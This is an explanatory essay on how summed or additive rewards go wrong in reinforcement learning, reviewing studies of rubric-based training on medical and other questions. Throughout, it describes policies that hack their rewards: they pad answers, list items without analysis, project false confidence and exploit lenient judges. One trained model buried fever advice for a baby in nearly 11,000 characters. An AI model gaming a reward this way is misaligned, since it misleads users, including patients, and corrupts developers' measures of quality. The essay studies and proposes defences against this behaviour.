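Suppose the true value of an answer is x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are attributes that vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. At any given level of x₁, the other attribute averages ½, so the value averages ½x₁. The same holds for x₂, and the best additive approximation is

½x₁ + ½x₂ − ¼

The sum differs from the true value by (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½). This error has a variance of 1/144 and the true value has a variance of 7/144, so the sum explains 6/7 of the variance. Its correlation with the true value is 0.93.

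Now suppose that a policy has a limited budget, such as a maximum length, and that x₂ uses it up twice as fast as x₁:

x₁ + 2x₂ = 1

The additive model weights both attributes equally, so a policy that maximises its score puts the whole budget into the attribute that uses less of it per unit and chooses (1, 0). The model scores this answer at 0.25, but its true value is zero. The best choice is (0.5, 0.25), which the model correctly scores at 0.125 but ranks below (1, 0).

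How often the sum picks the better of two answers depends on which answers a tester compares:

| Answers compared | Sum picks the better one |
|---|---|
| Any two random answers | 92% |
| Two random answers, each better on one attribute | 83% |
| Two random answers that use the whole budget | 50% |

In half of all random pairs, one answer is better on both attributes, and the sum always ranks those pairs correctly. All its mistakes occur in the other half, where each answer is better on one attribute. Every pair along the budget line is of this second kind, and there the sum does no better than chance.

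Noisy labels make the problem harder to see. If annotators choose the better answer only 75% of the time, the true formula predicts 75% of their choices between random answers and the sum predicts 71%. A developer could easily attribute this four-point gap to something else.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes recommended weighted sums for practical decisions such as graduate admissions. He noted that different sets of weights usually give similar results as long as the attributes are not negatively correlated. For example, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of .80 if X and Y are uncorrelated, but if the correlation between X and Y is −.80, the two totals are uncorrelated. Along the budget line, the correlation between x₁ and x₂ is −1, so a limited budget removes one of the main reasons the choice of weights usually matters little.

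*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that failed in a similar way. Training with a linear reward improved the agent's use of evidence and lowered its costs, but fewer of its answers were exactly right.

The additive model fails in the budget example because it is linear, not because it is additive. Adding the logarithms of the attributes would give the same ranking as the product, and so pick (0.5, 0.25). But if the developer allowed curves in the additive model and fitted it to the true values by least squares, the best curves would still be the straight lines above. To find the logarithmic curves, the developer would have to fit either the ranking or the logarithm of the value.

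Whether taking logarithms loses anything depends on what the original numbers mean. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues that if developers only have comparisons, there may be no meaningful true reward beyond the order of the answers. In that case, taking logarithms loses nothing when a policy has to choose a single best answer, but the gaps between scores still matter for training on average reward.

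### An effect that changes sign

Logarithms cannot help when a confident tone makes a right answer more useful and a wrong answer more harmful. Suppose that 80% of the answers in the training data are right, whatever their tone, and half are confident. The additive scores in this table are the best fit to those data:

| Answer | True value | Additive score |
|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | 1 | 0.95 |
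| Right and hedged | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Wrong and hedged | 0.2 | 0 |
| Wrong and confident | 0 | 0.20 |

Confidence adds 0.3 to the value of a right answer and subtracts 0.2 from the value of a wrong one. Its average effect in the training data is therefore 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2. The additive model adds 0.2 to the score of every confident answer.

The additive model explains 91% of the variance in true value, and it scores the better of two randomly drawn answers of different kinds higher 97% of the time. It ranks a pair wrongly only when both answers are wrong and one is confident, which is rare in these data.

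On hard questions, where only 30% of answers are right, the average effect of confidence is 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.2 = −0.05. The same test gives an accuracy of about 65% on these questions, because many more pairs consist of two wrong answers.

Suppose a developer trains a policy against the additive score, and the policy learns to sound confident all the time without becoming more accurate. On hard questions, this reward hacking raises its average score from 0.325 to 0.425 but lowers the true value of its answers from 0.325 to 0.30. A policy that sounded confident only when it was right would have achieved a true value of 0.44.

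No policy can always distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, but a good reward should encourage it to hedge when it assigns a low probability to being right. With these values, a confident tone is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 40%. The additive reward gives confidence the same 0.2 bonus whatever that chance is.

No rescaling can remove this reversal, just as none can in the example of the right dose and the confident tone. Weights that depend on the prompt could reward confidence on easy questions and penalise it on hard ones. But the model would need a term for the combination of confidence and correctness to score confidence differently in right and wrong answers to the same question.

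*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the general problem by splitting a reward into a true part and a spurious part. The two may be correlated in the training data but not when people use the system. Training on the reward can then reduce the share of acceptable answers, even though the reward looked predictive beforehand. Additivity is only one source of a spurious part, and a reward model that responded to length would have the same problem.

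### Does accuracy predict what training will do?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons they did not use to fit it. Several experiments have measured how well this accuracy predicts the quality of the policy trained with the reward model.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made ten reward models by reversing different shares of the training labels. They treated each model as the truth and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, and measured how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved when it relied on a substitute. The rank correlation between this measure and the substitute's accuracy was 0.75 when the policy generated several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, and 0.61 with reinforcement learning, which changes the policy more. Substitutes with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different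 results.

The relationship was weaker in a more varied test. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models against 13 existing reward models and treated another reward model's scores as the truth. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement was below 0.4, and negative in some settings. They predicted improvement somewhat better with a measure that ignores mistakes about answers scoring below the policy's current average, since training moves the policy away from those answers anyway.

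A reward model that predicts preferences less well does not always produce a worse policy. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared reward models that differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences, and the policies trained with them performed about equally well across 12 standard control tasks.

These experiments did not compare additive rewards with non-additive ones, so they cannot show how much harm additivity does. But they do show that a reward model's accuracy does not reliably predict what happens when a policy maximises the reward.

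One reason is that accuracy counts mistakes about good and bad answers equally, while training depends mostly on the answers with the highest scores. In a standard idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β controls how strongly training holds the policy near its starting point. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the factor for an answer with reward 1 is about 22,000 times the factor for an answer with reward 0.

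Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this model in *Chasing the Tail* to calculate what happens when a reward ranks some answers in reverse order. Mistakes about the best answers did little harm at first, but policies got much worse as training moved them further from the starting point. When a reward ranked only the top 10% of answers correctly, the results were close to ideal after a moderate amount of training. Wen and colleagues found something similar in reinforcement learning experiments, where accuracy was more informative if the preferred answers in the test were among the best.

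This explains why the sum fails in the product example only when there is a budget. Without one, the sum and the product both rank (1, 1) first, so a policy that maximises the sum gives the best answer. The budget rules out (1, 1), and the sum is wrong about which remaining answer is best.

Training on an additive reward can fail even when the right answers score highest. Shang and colleagues trained a language model on prompts with two extra instructions, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction the model followed, and the other gave one point only for following both. Both rewards are highest for the same answers. But when the model could already follow one instruction much more often than the other, it sometimes learned only the easier one under the additive reward and learned both under the all-or-nothing reward. For some other pairs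 of instructions, the model learned both quickly under the additive reward but not under the all-or-nothing reward. A model that almost never follows both instructions gets little to learn from an all-or-nothing reward, so replacing a sum with a product doesn't always help.

### When is a sum good enough?

If an additive score is always within ε of the true value of any answer the policy could give, the highest-scoring answer can be at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the score may overrate the former by ε and underrate the latter by ε. If ε is small compared with the differences in value that matter, the approximation is safe however hard a policy maximises it.

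Held-out accuracy cannot establish that an additive model will stay reliable when it is optimised, because it measures how often the model is wrong about typical answers rather than how large its error can be on any one answer. In the product example, the typical error is 1/12, or about 0.08, but the error at (1, 0) is 0.25. The policy goes to that corner because the sum is too high there.

A sum is also good enough if it only has to rank answers like those in the test. A university that uses a sum to choose among existing applicants is in roughly this position, because the applicants resemble earlier ones. But a policy in training can produce answers unlike any that annotators have judged. Sums are safer when more of every attribute is always better and the policy can improve all of them together, as in the product example without a budget.

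An additive model's accuracy is weak evidence for or against additive values, and low accuracy may simply mean that annotators are inconsistent. Comparing the model with one that includes interactions is more informative. If the interactions clearly improve predictions on held-out data, the additive model is missing something. If they don't, the two models may rank too few of the test pairs differently for the comparison to show a difference. In the confidence example, they rank only 3% of pairs differently.

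Birnbaum recommended testing for the specific deviations that an additive model rules out instead of relying on overall fit. A reward model's developer can look for pairs of answers that the additive and interactive versions rank differently, and ask annotators to compare the answers in each pair. The developer can also repeat the comparisons during training with answers from the current policy. If the reward model's accuracy falls during training, the policy is moving towards answers that the model scores wrongly, though the fall alone would not show that additivity is the cause.

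## Does adding up scores cause reward hacking?

Adding up scores seems to cause some reward hacking, though probably less than half of it in the experiment that tests the question most directly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) trained the same language model several times on the same medical criteria, changing only how the scores were combined into a reward. When the scores were added up, the trained model met more of the criteria but did much worse by a separate standard written by physicians. Other ways of combining the scores avoided about a third to two fifths of the damage.

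### Coverage and appropriateness

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on medical questions with long rubrics like the one for the patient in the car accident. At each of 300 steps, the model wrote eight answers to each of 64 questions. A judge model checked each answer against every criterion in the rubric, and training reinforced the answers that scored above the average for their question.

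The researchers then measured two things on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations:

- Rubric coverage is the score on criteria written for each particular conversation. It is the same kind of checklist score that training raises, and the one that developers usually publish.
- Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians wrote and that training never used. They ask whether the answer gets the decision right for this user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in text.

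The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored both, so no physician read the answers. On a separate set of answers that physicians had labelled, its agreement with the physicians' labels was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician.

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. These are averages over three runs with different random seeds. Most of the drop came early. When the researchers repeated the runs and tested the models on 300 conversations, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and ended at 23.8. It fell about as much in a model with 8 billion parameters, from 62.5 to 29.5.

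The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. One user in the benchmark writes only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria for that case. One criterion is that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care.

There is also evidence for the fall in appropriateness beyond the physicians' criteria. The researchers showed pairs of answers to two judge models without giving them a rubric. Among the medical pairs where each judge had a consistent preference, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in 66% and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%.

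### A fixed price for every criterion

The researchers' explanation is that each criterion contributes to a weighted sum at a fixed rate. Let pᵢ be the probability that an answer meets criterion i, wᵢ the criterion's weight and W the sum of the weights. Raising pᵢ by one percentage point always adds 0.01wᵢ/W to the expected reward E[R], however hard the criterion is to meet and whatever else the answer contains. A correct decision about urgency may carry the same weight as a reminder to drink water, but the decision takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks, while the reminder takes almost none. A policy can therefore earn points fastest by meeting the easiest criteria first. The researchers argue that the reward encourages this behavior, but they don't claim to prove that training will produce it.

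Grouping changes the price. Suppose an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group, and whether it meets one criterion is statistically independent of whether it meets another. The gain from improving criterion i is then

∂E[R]/∂pᵢ = (Wₖ / W) × (the product of pⱼ over the other criteria in the group)

where Wₖ is the total weight of the group. For example, a group might contain the decision about urgency, which the policy gets right 20% of the time, and the reminder to drink water, which it includes 90% of the time. Each has a weight of 5. Under a sum, one more percentage point on either is worth 0.05 points. If the two must hold together, one more percentage point is worth 0.09 points for the decision and 0.02 for the reminder. The policy now gains more from improving the criterion it usually fails.

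Large groups weaken this effect. If a group has ten criteria and an answer meets each of them half the time, the other nine are all met in only one of 512 answers, so meeting any one criterion more often adds almost nothing to the average reward. The assumption that the criteria are statistically independent is also rough, since a good answer tends to meet many of them at once.

In practice, the reward for meeting a criterion also depends on how reliably the judge recognises it. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* tested one judge on criteria with known answers and found that meeting a criterion raised the expected yes-or-no verdict by only 0.71 on average, with wide variation between criteria.

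Evidence that policies meet the easiest criteria first is mixed. *RISE-RL* (2026) tracked 391 criteria for 16 health questions while Qwen3-4B trained on an ordinary rubric reward. After 100 steps, the model met 78% of the criteria it already did well on before training and 16% of the difficult ones. After 300 steps, it met 83% and 26%. Most of the difficult criteria remained unmet, as we would expect if policies meet the easiest ones first, but between steps 100 and 300 the model improved more on the difficult criteria than on the easy ones.

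In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) replaced the sum with an estimate of an answer's overall quality, inferred from the whole pattern of verdicts and taking account of how hard each criterion was. They sorted the criteria in each of two datasets into four levels of difficulty. At every level except the easiest, the policy trained on this estimate met 2.8 to 5.6 percentage points more of the criteria than one trained on the sum, and its answers were typically shorter. That fits the idea that a sum gives too little weight to hard criteria. However, they trained each version only once, and the advantage in average score disappeared with two other starting models.

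### Editing answers before training

The price argument makes predictions that researchers can check without training a policy. For *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, they took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them in ways that imitate what trained policies do, and measured how each edit changed the reward. The table multiplies the changes by 100:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | One holistic score | ProRubric |
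|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

ProRubric is the researchers' own method, which groups the criteria and also rewrites them.

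Under the weighted sum, naming one item raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a paraphrase changes it. The sum therefore encourages a policy to name more items and barely discourages it from leaving out the most important advice.

Grouping the criteria removed the reward for naming an item, but it did not make the key advice more valuable. This may be because the formula for grouped criteria gives an answer no points for the group if it fails any criterion in it. If an answer already fails another criterion, deleting the advice doesn't lower its score further. Grouping seems to help mainly by giving no points for isolated additions, and less by protecting the critical decision.

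The researchers tested each edit separately, so their results don't show whether the effects interact. They infer that an answer that drops the decision and adds a term would gain overall under the sum, since 7.3 − 0.9 is positive. That is reasonable for a sum if the judge's verdicts on the two changes don't affect each other. For grouped criteria, nobody can work out the combined effect from the two separate ones, so measuring it would take the four-version test, which includes an answer with both edits.

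### What happened when the scores combined differently

The researchers trained policies on three alternatives to the sum:

- For the grouped version, they sorted each checklist into two to five groups and told the judge that every criterion in a group must hold. They did not change the wording of the criteria.
- For the holistic version, the judge read the whole checklist and gave the answer one score from 1 to 10, a method that Gunjal and colleagues had also tried.
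- For ProRubric, a language model rewrote each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause, a condition under which the answer earns nothing for that group.

In the car accident rubric, for example, ProRubric turns the 32 criteria into four groups: recognising the emergency (59 points), explaining possible causes (118), describing the likely tests (36) and communicating clearly (20). An answer fails the emergency group if it presents the situation as not urgent.

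The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, with the untrained model for comparison:

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
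| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |

The three alternatives raised appropriateness and coverage together, so they did not work simply by making the policy learn less. The difference is also larger than the variation between runs. The worst of the three runs with grouped criteria scored 31.9 on appropriateness, while the best run with summed scores reached 28.4.

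When the researchers halved the maximum length, answers became 42% shorter, but appropriateness rose by only about one point. Length therefore can't explain the advantage of training on the holistic score, which produced much longer answers that scored almost ten points higher. Length may still do some harm, because even the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

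Changing the weights did not help either. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no points for formatting or duplicates, and subtracted a point for needless tests. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also found that changing the weights did worse than leaving them alone. But randomly leaving out 30% or 50% of the criteria during training did reduce reward hacking. Dropping some criteria doesn't by itself make the others interact, so a developer may be able to reduce hacking while still adding up scores.

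The researchers also tried a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. A larger β means a stronger penalty:

| β | Sum: appropriateness | Sum: coverage | ProRubric: appropriateness | ProRubric: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 | 32.1 | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 0.005 | 25.8 | 28.8 | 36.9 | 30.2 |
| 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 48.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 53.6 | 28.4 |

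When the reward was the sum of the scores, weak KL penalties reduced coverage and barely improved appropriateness. The strongest penalty restored most of the appropriateness but left coverage less than two points above the untrained model's. The researchers conclude that a KL penalty helps only by stopping the policy from learning.

That conclusion fits the sum better than ProRubric. At β = 0.01, ProRubric kept nearly half of its gain in coverage and lost only 6 points of appropriateness relative to the untrained model. The researchers had predicted that ProRubric would lead the sum by at least 10 points of appropriateness at β = 0.005 and at least 5 at β = 0.04. The leads were 11.1 and 4.3, so only the first prediction held.

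One more comparison shows that a model can have high coverage without low appropriateness. The researchers trained another copy of the model to imitate published answers, each of which was the best of six by rubric score. This copy had about the same coverage as ProRubric and scored 66.3 on appropriateness, well above the untrained model. It improved on both measures, although the researchers describe the gap between ProRubric and the untrained model as a trade-off between coverage and appropriateness. However, its score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 65.2 to 59.5.

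### How much of the loss comes from the sum?

Training on the sum lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points. Grouping the unchanged criteria recovered 8.9 of those points, or 32%, while the holistic score and ProRubric each recovered 38%. GPT-5.6-luna scored every model much lower, but the three alternatives still recovered 31% to 41% of the loss. For the 8-billion-parameter model, grouping recovered about a third of the loss, and the holistic score and ProRubric each recovered about half. The way scores are combined clearly affects the size of the loss, but much of it remains with all three alternatives.

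These comparisons don't perfectly isolate the effect of addition, because the alternatives also change the judge's task. The judge gives a verdict on every criterion for the sum, but only one verdict per group for grouped criteria, and it may be stricter or more careless when considering several requirements at once. A cleaner test would use the same individual verdicts for both rewards, adding them for one and multiplying them within each group for the other.

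Lv and colleagues came closer to such a test by keeping the criterion scores and changing only the formula that combined them. On 500 HealthBench conversations, a policy trained on the sum scored 56.7. A strict rule, which gave no credit for a criterion if the answer failed its prerequisite, lowered the score to 54.6. Their own method, which reduced the credit instead of removing it, raised the score to 62.9. These results are evidence against the idea that a stricter formula is always better, although rubric scores are closer to a measure of coverage than of appropriateness.

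The partial-credit version of ProRubric supports the same conclusion. The judge scored each group from 0 to 3 instead of passing or failing it, and appropriateness hardly changed. The researchers therefore don't claim that strict conjunction is the best rule. They argue that the successful versions are alike in that no criterion earns points on its own.

They attribute the remaining loss to adding points across groups. ProRubric still does this, so an answer to the car accident question could fail the emergency group completely and still earn 174 of the 233 points, or 75%. If they are right, merging everything into a single group should help by removing that sum, but the single-group version scored 36.9, almost exactly the same as ordinary ProRubric. The holistic score, which does not add up groups either, reached 36.7.

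The researchers note that a single group gives a weaker learning signal. For about two thirds of the training questions, all eight answers received the same reward, so the policy could not learn which was better. The weaker signal may explain why coverage was lower, at 33.5 instead of 35.0. It does not explain the low appropriateness well, because a policy that learns less should stay closer to the untrained model, which scored 54.1, as the policies with strong KL penalties did. The policy trained with a single group had clearly changed, since its answers were more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

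A simpler possibility is that every version still rewarded the same long list of things. Requiring an answer to meet 30 criteria together doesn't shorten the list, and a policy can satisfy the list while burying the most important advice. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar reversal and attributes it to criteria missing from the rubric. In the ProRubric study, adding one criterion about answering the question and staying in scope raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 when scores were summed, almost as much as grouping did. That criterion covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so some improvement was to be expected.

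### Complements or diminishing returns?

*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), by a team at the Korean company NAVER, compared a sum with a holistic score on a much larger model, with 31 billion parameters. After 200 training steps, the policy trained on the sum scored 56.2 on the difficult part of HealthBench, and the policy trained on the holistic score scored 50.5. But the first policy's answers were about twice as long, and after an adjustment that penalises length it scored 3.8, against 31.9 for the other. In training, the policy trained on the sum met 90% of the positive criteria, while the other met 73%.

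The NAVER team suggests that a judge who gives one overall score stops raising it once further details no longer matter much. A summed score still rises with each additional criterion the answer meets, so the policy keeps adding details. This difference would come from diminishing returns, and does not require some criteria to be worth more when the answer meets others.

Diminishing returns and conjunction are opposite kinds of interaction. Suppose the reward is the square root of the number of criteria met. With two criteria, the interaction contrast is √2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −0.59, so the criteria are substitutes. If the answer must meet both to earn a point, the contrast is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so they are complements. In the ProRubric study, the holistic score and the grouped criteria gave similar results. If the NAVER team is right about the holistic score, the two methods can't both be treating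 criteria as complements. Both may work because they reward meeting one more easy criterion less than a sum does.

This explanation is still a guess, because neither study measured the interaction contrast in its judge and the NAVER team trained most of its configurations only once. A developer could test it by applying a curve, such as a square root, to the ordinary sum, so that additions to an answer that already scores well would earn less reward. If appropriateness rose as much as it did with grouping, diminishing returns would be enough to explain the improvement.

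### Why medicine suffers most

Summed rewards did not damage answers in every field. The researchers behind ProRubric also trained policies for science, dialogue and writing. For this comparison they measured appropriateness with four general criteria: whether an answer deals with the main request first, suits the user's situation, avoids needless or repeated material, and separates well-supported claims from uncertain ones. The table compares the change in this score with what the summed reward paid for two kinds of edit:

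| Field | Change after training on the sum | Change after training on ProRubric | Reward for naming an item | Reward for unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

The researchers attribute the pattern partly to what the criteria require. Many medical criteria require only that the answer mention something, so a policy can satisfy them by naming it. A science criterion may require deriving a threshold energy, which takes work. In science, naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases.

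Rewarding names fits the large loss in medicine, but it predicts the smallest loss in science, which had the second-largest. The researchers therefore propose a second cause, that summed rewards also give credit for correct material nobody requested. That could explain the loss in science, but the writing reward gave more credit for such material than the science or dialogue rewards did, and writing improved. The researchers say they don't know why.

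The rubrics also differed. Science questions had 7.5 criteria on average, some with negative weights, while questions in the other fields had about 27 to 32 positively weighted ones. With only four fields, the researchers could not separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric.

It is also less clear that the science answers got worse. On a subset of the questions, the trained policy dealt with the main request slightly more often than the untrained model did. The trained policy's score fell mainly because its answers included needless material and were less well adapted to the user. When judges compared whole answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained policy in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna favored the untrained model in 90% of the pairs where it had a consistent preference. The judges disagreed about whether a more complete answer was worth its extra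 length. The overdose answer to the bicarbonate question, by contrast, earned points for details while failing at the main task.

The evidence that adding up scores itself causes the loss is also weaker in science than in dialogue. In dialogue, grouping the unchanged criteria recovered the whole loss in the one run that tested it, and a holistic score recovered most of it in three runs. In science, grouping, a holistic score, and rewriting the criteria one by one while still adding them up each recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost. ProRubric, which both groups and rewrites the criteria, recovered 7.5. In writing, where training on the sum had already improved the answers, a holistic score improved them by another 7.6 points.

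## What else explains reward hacking?

In the ProRubric experiments, much of the damage remained even when the researchers stopped adding up scores, so the sum cannot be the only fault in those rewards. A reward can be faulty in four ways:

- It may lack an attribute that people care about. A rubric for the baby with a fever might have no criterion about whether a worried parent can find the important advice quickly.
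- The judge may get an attribute wrong, for example by crediting an answer with explaining why the bicarbonate dose is only partial when the answer merely advises caution.
- The formula may combine correct scores wrongly, as when an answer that recommends an overdose earns points for citing the patient's values.
- A learned reward model may have too little data about the answers that the policy ends up giving. It may be accurate on ordinary answers but have to guess about answers four times as long.

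Each fault lets the reward rise while quality falls, so a developer needs separate tests to tell them apart:

| Fault | Test | Sign of this fault |
|---|---|---|
| Missing attribute | Find pairs of answers that meet exactly the same criteria, and ask people to compare them | People consistently prefer one of the two |
| Misjudged attribute | Have better judges apply the same criteria and formula to the same answers | Much of the gain in reward disappears |
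| Wrong combination | Using correct verdicts, ask people what one criterion is worth with and without another | Its worth changes, but the formula keeps it fixed |
| Too little data | Collect comparisons of the policy's current answers and refit the same kind of model | The refitted model ranks both old and new answers correctly |

A formula that uses only the verdicts must give the same score to two answers with identical verdicts, so changing the formula cannot make up for a missing attribute. But a developer can repair a wrong formula by adding a criterion, such as one that gives points only when an answer both cites the patient's values and gives the right dose.

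Refitting the model can hide a wrong formula. In the earlier example of confident answers, refitting the additive model to hard questions would turn its bonus for confidence into a small penalty, which suits those questions but makes the model worse on the original ones. The last test in the table therefore checks the old answers as well as the new ones.

### Judges that give credit too easily

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for misjudged attributes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical and science rubrics, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more reliable GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three stronger models from different companies then graded the same answers with the same criteria and formula, so any difference between the two sets of scores must come from the judging.

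Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit and calculated the share of that credit that all three stronger judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, the weak training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, the strong one, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. In medicine, the policy trained with the weak judge got worse on HealthBench after step 200, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

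The two judges made similar kinds of mistake, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In about a third of the 53,447 cases where a judge wrongly gave credit, the criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. Developers who want to replace a sum with a requirement that several criteria hold together would therefore be relying on the kind of verdict that went wrong most often here.

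A better judge is the obvious remedy, but it costs more. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, the judge reserved for evaluation cost about 20 times as much as the one used in training.

Some checks on a judge do not need a stronger judge. *MetaRubric* (2026) proposes removing the evidence that a criterion requires and seeing whether the judge still gives credit. If it does, the credit did not depend on that evidence. This check would not catch a judge that gives credit for evidence that is present but wrong.

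Mahmoud and colleagues describe another check, which uses the policy itself. They give the policy the rubric, have it generate answers, and calculate how probable those answers would have been without the rubric. As the policy learns what the rubric requires, having the rubric makes less difference. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking or grew partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the stronger judges' scores peaked. A developer could use this measure to decide when to stop training, although it does not correct the judge.

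### Qualities that no criterion covers

Better judging did not fully solve the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy on medical questions with the strong judge, then had the three stronger models compare its answers with the original model's. These judges chose the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but chose the original model's on 78.4% when they did not.

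The judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on separate qualities, without using the rubric:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the disagreement to what the criteria reward. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was for including something in the answer, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% was for the truth of claims or the absence of something unwanted. During training, the share of criteria about content that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the others that it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

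Judges with and without the rubric could disagree even if no attribute is missing. A judge without the rubric might care about the same things but give less credit for the twentieth fact than for the first, which would be a fault in the formula that combines the verdicts. The false claims are better evidence of a missing attribute. If an answer adds a false statement that no criterion covers, its verdicts stay the same, so no formula based on those verdicts can lower its reward.

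The results also give a rough idea of how much misjudging matters. In medicine, overall quality, rated without the rubric, fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The strong judge therefore avoided 58% of the loss in medicine and 81% in science. Regrouping the medical criteria in the ProRubric experiments recovered a smaller share than either of these, but the two projects used different policies and measured quality differently. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each configuration only once and used only language models to judge quality.

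To fix a missing attribute, a developer has to add a criterion for it, as the ProRubric researchers did for staying in scope. But somebody has to think of the criterion first. Experts can list the facts a good answer should contain, but they can't easily list every way an answer could be misleading, padded or subtly false. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether adding more such criteria would restore quality, so their explanation rests on a correlation.

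### Reward hacking without a sum

Reward hacking does not require a formula that adds up scores for separate attributes. According to *Rubric Dropout*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed in 2023 that a policy trained against a learned reward model first improves by a more trustworthy measure, then gets worse. Such a reward model is not restricted to adding up attribute scores.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, found the same pattern in a more recent reward model. They trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model on comparisons and used it to train a policy on prompts from the same collection. They measured true quality with a larger reward model fitted to the full collection. The larger model's score for the policy rose slowly and then fell, while the reward the policy was trained on kept rising.

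They then tried adding information about attributes. Their joint model is a single network with two outputs. One is an ordinary reward, which they fit to comparisons. The other is a list of scores for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, which they fit to ratings. Training minimises the sum of the two errors, so the network has to learn features useful for both tasks.

To test the model on unfamiliar prompts, they fitted it to one collection of comparisons and took the policy's prompts from another. They kept attribute ratings only for answers already in the comparison data, so the ratings added information but no new answers. In one test they trained a policy with reinforcement learning, and in the other they generated up to 405 answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward.

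Two earlier remedies each failed one of these tests. The true score fell during reinforcement learning with a reward model that separates length from quality, and it fell when a reward model that also learns to generate text was used to choose among many answers. With the joint model, the true score kept rising in both tests.

The joint model was also more accurate. On RewardBench, its ordinary reward scored 71.0, compared with 64.2 for a model fitted only to the same 40,000 comparisons. With 400,000 comparisons, the scores were 72.8 and 68.2. The attribute scores also improved. In a larger network with 7 billion parameters, their average scored 79.9, compared with 66.0 when the network learned from attribute ratings alone.

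Zhang and colleagues average the attribute scores, so a high score on one attribute can make up for a low score on another. This conflicts with their suggestion that attribute scores reduce hacking because a policy cannot get a high total by being helpful while ignoring verbosity.

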